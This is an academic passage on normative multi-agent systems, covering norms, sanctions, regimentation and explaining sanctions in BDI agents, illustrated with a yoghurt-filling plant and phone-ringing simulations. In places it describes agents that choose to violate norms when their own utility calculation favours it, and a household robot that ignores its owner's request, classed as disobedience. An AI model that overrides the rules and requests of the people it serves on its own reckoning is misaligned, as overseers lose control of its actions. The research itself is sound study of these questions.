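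Each norm has a condition that activates it and another that ends it. Suppose the emergency is in area 2, and areas 3 and 6 are also unsafe. The general prohibition then produces two specific ones, and the interpreter attaches the resulting constraints to the steps of the plan:

```
isolate(2)
evacuate(2,Y)   with Y ≠ 3 and Y ≠ 6
reroute(2,Z)    with 3 ≤ Z ≤ 5
```

Meneguzzi and colleagues rank the plans by utility instead of taking the first plan that satisfies all these constraints. Taking the first one would be simplest, but the agent could then never violate a norm, even if it had no other way to reach its goal. A plan gains utility if it succeeds and if it complies with norms, and loses utility for each violation. If area 3 were the only place with room for more people, the agent might take them there despite the prohibition, provided that the benefit outweighed the penalty.

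Such an agent could explain why it broke a norm by citing the two amounts it compared. As with the notes on Jo's coffee, someone has to supply the numbers, and the paper leaves the utility functions to the designer. Nu-BDI also doesn't represent sanctions explicitly. The penalty is a number in the agent's own calculation, and no other agent has to detect the violation or decide how to respond.

Other designs give the agent less choice about whether to follow a norm. The BOID architecture settles conflicts between obligations and desires by a fixed order of priority, so a "socially responsible" agent always puts its obligations first. The original version of NoA discards any action that would violate a norm the agent has adopted. Both kinds of agent can give a norm as their reason, but they never weigh that norm against anything else.

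### When violation is impossible

Regimentation goes further and prevents agents from violating the norm at all. NPL supports regimentation through norms that declare a state of affairs unacceptable, so that the system should reverse that state. In the plant, a float that shut the valve at the maximum level would have a similar effect. The valve agent could then misjudge the flow without overfilling the bottle, so the unit agent would have no violation to judge or sanction.

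"Why did the bottle not overflow?" could still be answered by pointing to the float, but the only decision involved would be the designer's decision to install it. The beer robot's limit is similar because it is not a norm that the robot could break.

Regimentation makes violation permanently impossible, whereas the sanction that Nardin and colleagues call incapacitation does so only for a limited period. Their example is suspending an energy broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days. Taking a filling station out of use until someone repairs it would have the same effect. Incapacitation leaves a decision to explain, because somebody chose it in response to a violation.

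### Who makes each decision

Yan, Nardin and colleagues, in *A Unified View on Regulation Management in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), divide the management of norms into four capabilities: creating, regimenting, enforcing and adapting them. The decision whether to comply is not on their list. They regard it as the agent's own, which others may influence but not control. It belongs in a list of decisions that someone may want explained, however, so the table includes it:

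| Decision | Who can make it | In the yoghurt plant |
|---|---|---|
| Create a norm | The designer, in their analysis | The designers |
| Make violation impossible | The organisation, sometimes by means of the environment | No one, in the printed norms |
| Comply or not | The agent subject to the norm | No one: bad fills are errors |
| Sanction or not, and how | The organisation or the agents | The unit and plant agents, by fixed conditions |
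| Change a norm | The organisation or the agents | No one |

Agents cannot regiment each other in this scheme, because they are autonomous by definition. In 2024, Yan and colleagues wrote that architectures such as BOID regiment norms. Under the 2025 view, however, an agent built to obey norms is following its own strategy rather than being regimented.

Yan and colleagues classified eleven existing frameworks. In eight, the organisation manages the norms. Only two, including the architecture from the yoghurt plant, leave this to the agents. In the last one, ANTE, a central component enforces contracts, while the agents negotiate changes to them.

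Leaving norms to the agents makes it easier to respond to local conditions, but it takes extra work on coordination and alignment, according to Yan's October 2024 slides, *Normative Agent-Centric Approach*. For example, two unit agents with different thresholds could treat equally inaccurate valve agents differently. An explanation would then have to identify whose norm led to the sanction, which was unnecessary in the house because there was only one set of norms.

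Changing a norm is the least developed of these capabilities. Some frameworks only switch norms on and off under conditions written beforehand, while others have to revise the whole organisation. Yan's *Perspectives on Regulation Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems* splits the task into detecting that a change is needed, designing it and putting it into effect. In the plant, an agent might detect that cleaning after three bad bottles of yoghurt never helps, design a rule that requires cleaning after one, and replace the old rule. The plant agent and unit agent can't yet make any of these decisions because the case study omits the Controller and the Legislator.

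Violations can also be evidence that a norm needs changing. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that assesses the kind of disobedience before choosing a response. It sanctions some disobedient agents but also logs their behaviour as a signal for reform. It sanctions trolls too, but excludes them from the reform process. The valve agent's violations are not disobedience, but they could still be a reason for reform. If every valve agent missed the range for a thick yoghurt, the range might be too narrow, yet the unit agents would keep sanctioning them for missing it.

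## Explaining a sanction to a developer, a designer and an end-user

Suppose a filling station in the yoghurt plant recalibrates one of its valves and an operator asks why. The unit agent stores its norms and sanction rules explicitly, so most of the answer is already in its memory, but nobody has yet built a tool to turn it into an explanation.

Yan and colleagues concluded their 2024 work on sanctions by saying that it "opens the path" to explaining how norms function in a system, and suggested extending their three-level framework. Yan's 2025 doctoral paper, *Self-Adaptive Regulation Mechanisms for a Trustworthy and Sustainable Industry of the Future*, lists this as future work. She wants agents to justify their decisions about managing and changing norms to other agents and to people in different roles. Her poster of the same title proposes extending the three levels to an agent's representation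 of regulations and its decisions about them, and lists explainability under future experiments.

The sanctioning has therefore been implemented, but the explaining is only planned. None of these sources defines an event, an explanation function or a mapping for the norms an agent holds. The closest published proposal is the set of norm events that Yan and colleagues sketched in 2026 for the house-building organisation.

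The poster gives a reason to expect that the extension could work. Agents would store regulations as beliefs, and their ways of enforcing and changing those regulations as plans. The Jason logger already records beliefs and plans, so it could record a new sanction and the plan that responds to it. But it would miss any step that creates no belief, such as when the interpreter checks a sanction rule and finds that it does not apply.

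### Four new events

The following example only illustrates how the extension might look. It continues the case of the milk bottle that should have held 190 to 210 millilitres but received 180. This is the valve agent's second bad bottle in a row, and the agent's image is 0.4, below an invented threshold of 0.5. The unit agent orders the valve agent to adjust its estimate of the flow rate.

The designer's narrative needs four events that the BDI vocabulary lacks:

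| Design-level event | What explains it | Logged event beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm Adopted | Nothing, if the designers supplied the norm | Norm Loaded (new) |
| Violation Detected | Norm Adopted; New Belief about the fill level | Obligation Unfulfilled (new) |
| Sanction Chosen | Violation Detected; New Belief about the valve agent's record | Belief Added, with the sanction as its content |
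| Sanction Applied | Sanction Chosen | Internal action `.send` finished |

In the notation used for the beer robot, the third row reads:

ρ¹(Sanction Chosen) = {Violation Detected, New Belief}

b¹(Sanction Chosen) = {Belief Added}

This function returns beliefs, unlike the functions that Yan and colleagues defined for single agents. The levels also agree if the developer's explanation function contains the same links. These links are easy to add because each new event has only one logged event beneath it. A belief from a sensor has two logged events beneath it, the percept and the addition of the belief, so the developer's function must return both.

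"Sanction Applied" here means only that the unit agent has sent its order. The valve agent's own log records whether the valve agent has changed its estimate. Yan and colleagues assume that agents always carry out sanctions, so the name doesn't mislead in their plant. If agents sometimes failed to carry them out, "Sanction Ordered" would be more accurate.

In the plant, the unit agent reads its norms from a file and does not decide whether to adopt them. If agents could change norms while running, "Norm Adopted" would need an explanation too. Yan proposes governing such changes with further norms. On her poster, a failure counts as a reason to look for a faulty norm, and a norm then obliges Alice to look for it. Once Alice has found one, Bob must design a replacement, and Carlos must put it into effect. These obligations could then explain how the new norm came about, using much the same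 events as the explanation of the sanction.

### One sanction, three explanations

With invented names and values, the developer's narrative might read:

1. The interpreter loads norms `n1` and `n2` and sanction rules `s1` and `s2`.
2. The unit agent perceives the fill level and adds the belief `level(valve1,b9,180)`.
3. The obligation from `n1`, to fill bottle `b9` with 190 to 210 ml of milk, becomes unfulfilled.
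4. The unit agent records a negative deviation of 10 ml, an image of 0.4 and two violations in a row.
5. The obligation from `n2` becomes unfulfilled.
6. The interpreter checks both rules. `s1` applies because 2 < 3, and `s2` does not.
7. It adds the belief `sanction(valve1,adjust_flow_rate(b9))`.
8. The unit agent selects the plan for this belief and sends `valve1` the signal `update_estimation`.

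The designer could read: "The unit agent chose to have valve agent 1 adjust its flow rate because bottle 9 violated the filling norm, the valve agent's image was low, and this was its second violation in a row. The norm required 190 to 210 ml, and the unit agent believed the bottle contained 180 ml."

The explanation for the operator could read: "The station ordered valve 1 to recalibrate because it underfilled a second bottle in a row and already had a poor record. The bottle contained 180 ml of milk instead of at least 190." It should mention the poor record because a valve with a good record could underfill two bottles without being recalibrated.

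The operator's answer agrees with the designer's only if "recalibration ordered" refers to the choice of the sanction, rather than the message that carries it out. The agreement rule requires a direct link to the violation, and the message is one link further away than the choice.

The designer's answer also depends on a connection between the bad fill and the sanction, which the program doesn't make because the sanction rules belong to `n2`, not `n1`. The explanation function would have to link the two by bottle number, so whoever writes it decides that the bad fill is the real reason. Yan and colleagues may have used `n2` because the interpreter might check rules attached to `n1` before the unit agent had updated its records.

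The valve agent has not violated either norm, because both place their obligations on the unit agent. Telling the valve agent "You broke the filling norm" would be a false explanation, even though its estimate caused the problem.

### Why not clean the valve, or do nothing?

An operator who suspects a clog might ask why the station recalibrated the valve instead of cleaning it. A contrastive answer needs only the difference between the two rules. The valve had underfilled two bottles in a row, and cleaning requires three. Davies and Esfandiari answer such questions from plans and an execution trace, and one could do the same with sanction rules. The log would have to store the count of consecutive underfilled bottles at the time of the decision, because the next bottle changes it.

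This works because the two conditions exclude each other. It would not work for the plant agent's two sanctions that share a condition. An agent that chose freely among several sanctions would have to record its preference, as Jo's agent does for coffee.

If the unit agent does nothing, the operator has no event to ask about. There could be several reasons for this, and they leave different traces:

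| Why there was no sanction | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| The fill level never reached the unit agent | Nothing about the level |
| The valve agent's image was above the threshold | A violation of `n1`, but no check of the sanction rules |
| The conditions of the sanction rules failed, as in Alice's emergency | Failed checks, if the logger records them |
| No plan responded to the sanction | A sanction among the beliefs, but no selected plan |

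A program could test these possibilities in order and report the first that fits. For a valve with a good image, the operator would read, "Valve 2 also underfilled a bottle, but its record was good, so the station took no action." Without this message, someone comparing the two valves might think the station had missed Valve 2's error.

### Conflicting norms, and reasons for following them

Suppose another norm requires the unit agent to finish each order within five minutes, and cleaning takes ten. After a third bad bottle, the unit agent calls for cleaning, which makes the order late. An explanation based on the links above would cite the time limit and the missed deadline. It would leave out the cleaning, and therefore the fact that the unit agent could not satisfy both norms.

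NPL(s) has no construct for ranking norms, and its interpreter tracks each obligation separately. The agent's first action depends on its plans and on the order in which Jason handles events. Saying that the agent "put quality before speed" would therefore be inventing a reason. If an agent had an explicit ranking, such as BOID's fixed priorities, an explanation could truthfully cite that ranking, and the narrative would then need another event to show how the agent resolved the conflict.

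Even without a conflict, citing a norm does not explain why the agent followed it. If someone asks why the station stopped at 200 ml, the answer "The norm requires 190 to 210 ml" leaves out that the new obligation triggered a plan, which the agent followed without considering alternatives. Yan and colleagues mention a design by Fagundes and colleagues in which an agent compares the expected utility of complying with a norm and of violating it, given the penalty and the chance of detection. Such an agent might cite the same norm when it complied because the expected penalty outweighed the benefit of a violation. It would overfill the bottle if that benefit increased enough, while the first agent would still comply. To distinguish them, an explanation needs to give the plan's trigger for the first agent and the two expected utilities for the second.

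### Giving norms as reasons for a ringing phone

In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms*, Agrawal, Ajmeri and Singh (2022) simulated agents that cite norms to others who may sanction them. Each agent decides whether its owner's phone should ring. Suppose Alice gets an urgent call from a relative during a meeting. Her agent has norms for ringing on urgent calls and on family calls, and another for ignoring calls in meetings. It lets the phone ring if the norms for ringing have the higher combined value.

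Without an explanation, the agents of the other people in the meeting see only a violation and sanction Alice. To explain the violation, her agent sends them the norms that supported ringing. Charlie's agent shares the norm about urgent calls but has none about family calls. It weighs the cited norms it shares against the norm Alice's agent violated. If it would also have let the phone ring, it accepts the explanation and does not sanction her.

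These are simulated learning agents rather than BDI programs. Their norms are if-then rules, which they generate partly at random and partly by recombining successful ones. Each rule has a predicted reward *p*, which the agent updates after receiving a reward *r*:

p ← p + β(r − p)

The learning rate β is 0.1, so a rule that predicted a reward of 0.5 but brought a reward of −1 would now predict 0.35. Sanctions count towards the reward, so an agent really follows a norm because it expects a good result, but its explanation includes only the norm and not the predicted reward.

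The agents moved between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room, and called family, friends, colleagues and strangers. Agrawal and colleagues compared agents with fixed norms, agents that learned norms without explaining their actions, and agents that did both. They ran each simulation eight times for 10,000 steps, in four kinds of society: selfish, considerate, pragmatic and mixed. Selfish agents considered only their own payoffs, considerate agents considered only other agents' payoffs, and pragmatic agents gave everyone's payoffs equal weight. The mixed society was half pragmatic, a quarter selfish and a quarter considerate.

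The first number in each cell is the average social experience, a weighted sum of payoffs. The second is cohesion, the share of actions that the people affected saw as complying with norms.

| Society | Fixed norms | Learning only | Learning and explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 0.68; 27% | 1.21; 56% | 1.94; 89% |
| Selfish | 0.68; 27% | 1.10; 49% | 1.55; 68% |
| Considerate | 0.69; 27% | 0.97; 70% | 1.93; 77% |
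| Mixed | 0.67; 27% | 1.12; 58% | 1.76; 78% |

Explanations improved both measures in every society. They also increased the share of agents following the norms that emerged, except in the selfish society, where the agents learned the same norms with or without explanations.

Part of the improvement follows from how Agrawal and colleagues set the payoffs. A neighbour normally loses one point when a phone rings in a library, but gains a point instead if the neighbour's agent accepts the explanation. In the pragmatic society, the explaining agents ended up with the norm of always ringing, even in libraries and meetings. A real person in a library might accept the reason for a call and still be disturbed by the ringing. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge setting the payoffs by hand, and report that the results are stable under other payoffs.

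Agents that revealed the whole context of a call did about as well as agents that explained their actions by citing norms. After 3,000 steps, cohesion was 74.25% for the first group and 73.77% for the second. So the benefit may come from sharing information in general rather than from citing norms. But citing norms revealed about 20% less of the context, which matters if Alice doesn't want the whole meeting to know who is calling.

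Later simulations varied what agents tell each other. In *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (2024), the enforcers are healthy agents who give hints to infected agents that enter public spaces. The infected agents learn from these hints as well as from sanctions. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024) returns to the violator's reasons. Its agents use values to choose what to reveal, and give only the information needed to justify a decision. They resolved conflicts better and had a better social experience than agents that shared everything or shared their rules. These agents are also simulated, so the results don't show how people would respond to such reasons.

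### BDI agents that explain themselves to each other

A valve agent can't use a dashboard, so if it is to learn why it received a sanction, the unit agent needs another way to tell it. Beaumont, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Inter-Agent Explainability in BDI Agents*, list what this would take:

- a protocol for requesting and sending explanations
- ways to record the material, both automatically and at the programmer's choice
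- identifiers for the parts of an agent's state, so that an agent can inspect them
- configurable methods for selecting material and generating an explanation from it
- a common format that both agents can process

One possible application they mention is explaining deviations from norms. Their prototype, written in the BDI language ASTRA, covers the three middle items but lacks the protocol and the common format.

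Beaumont, Yan and Collier began work on the format later in 2025, in *Towards an Ontology for Uniform Representations of Agent State*. An ontology here is a shared vocabulary that programs can process. In their example, a Jason agent brakes its car for a pedestrian whom the car behind has not detected. The ASTRA agent controlling the second car asks why. The Jason agent replies that it intended to slow down because it believed there was a pedestrian at the crosswalk. The ASTRA agent can then check whether it has a plan for pedestrians, and brake too.

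The levels of description help the agents find a common vocabulary. Two ASTRA agents could exchange implementation details, while a Jason agent and an ASTRA agent would use beliefs, goals and intentions. A BDI agent and an agent built on a language model might share only more general terms, such as wishes and constraints. Beaumont and colleagues call these terms the domain level, whereas in the framework for the beer robot the domain level is the vocabulary of the application. The ontology and the exchange between the cars are still only planned. Beaumont and colleagues also note that asking another agent for its type before requesting an explanation may take too long in traffic.

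### Why an enforcer needs the violator's reasons

In the plant, the valve agent never gets to explain a bad bottle before the unit agent sanctions it. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that detecting a violation is not enough to choose the right response, because the same behaviour can have different reasons. They distinguish four kinds of disobedience, by which they mean intentional violations:

| Kind | Example | What the agent offers | Response |
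|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | No justification | Sanction it and review the monitoring |
| Norm exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | A justification | Record the violation but waive or reduce the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images that promote breastfeeding, to change the ban | An explanation of why the rule should change | Sanction them and record the protest |
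| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off | Nothing | Sanction it and ignore it when considering reform |

A speed camera could record the same thing for both taxis. To tell them apart, the enforcer needs to know the reason for each violation and must check that it is true. In the proposed procedure, the enforcer tests whether the agent's argument is relevant, fits the agent's account and is consistent with reliable evidence. A violation that fits no other category counts as direct disobedience, so an agent that has a good reason but can't express it gets the ordinary sanction.

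In one of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, a household robot ignores a request for beer and goes to recharge its battery. They class this as direct disobedience, partly because the owner may be too drunk to notice. If the robot later gave its low battery as the reason, an enforcer could use its log to confirm that the battery was low and perhaps that this was the condition of its plan, but only with access to the log and a reason to trust it. Slavkovik and colleagues don't assume such access, since their agents' internal workings are unknown. They have not implemented the procedure, and it does not yet let an agent contest a decision.

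If a violation is unintentional, the agent may offer an excuse, meaning a reason why it could not comply. A clogged valve would be a good excuse for an underfilled bottle. The valve agent takes clogging into account when it estimates the flow, so it may have this information before the unit agent does. If the unit agent could ask for that information, it could order cleaning after the first bad bottle instead of the third.
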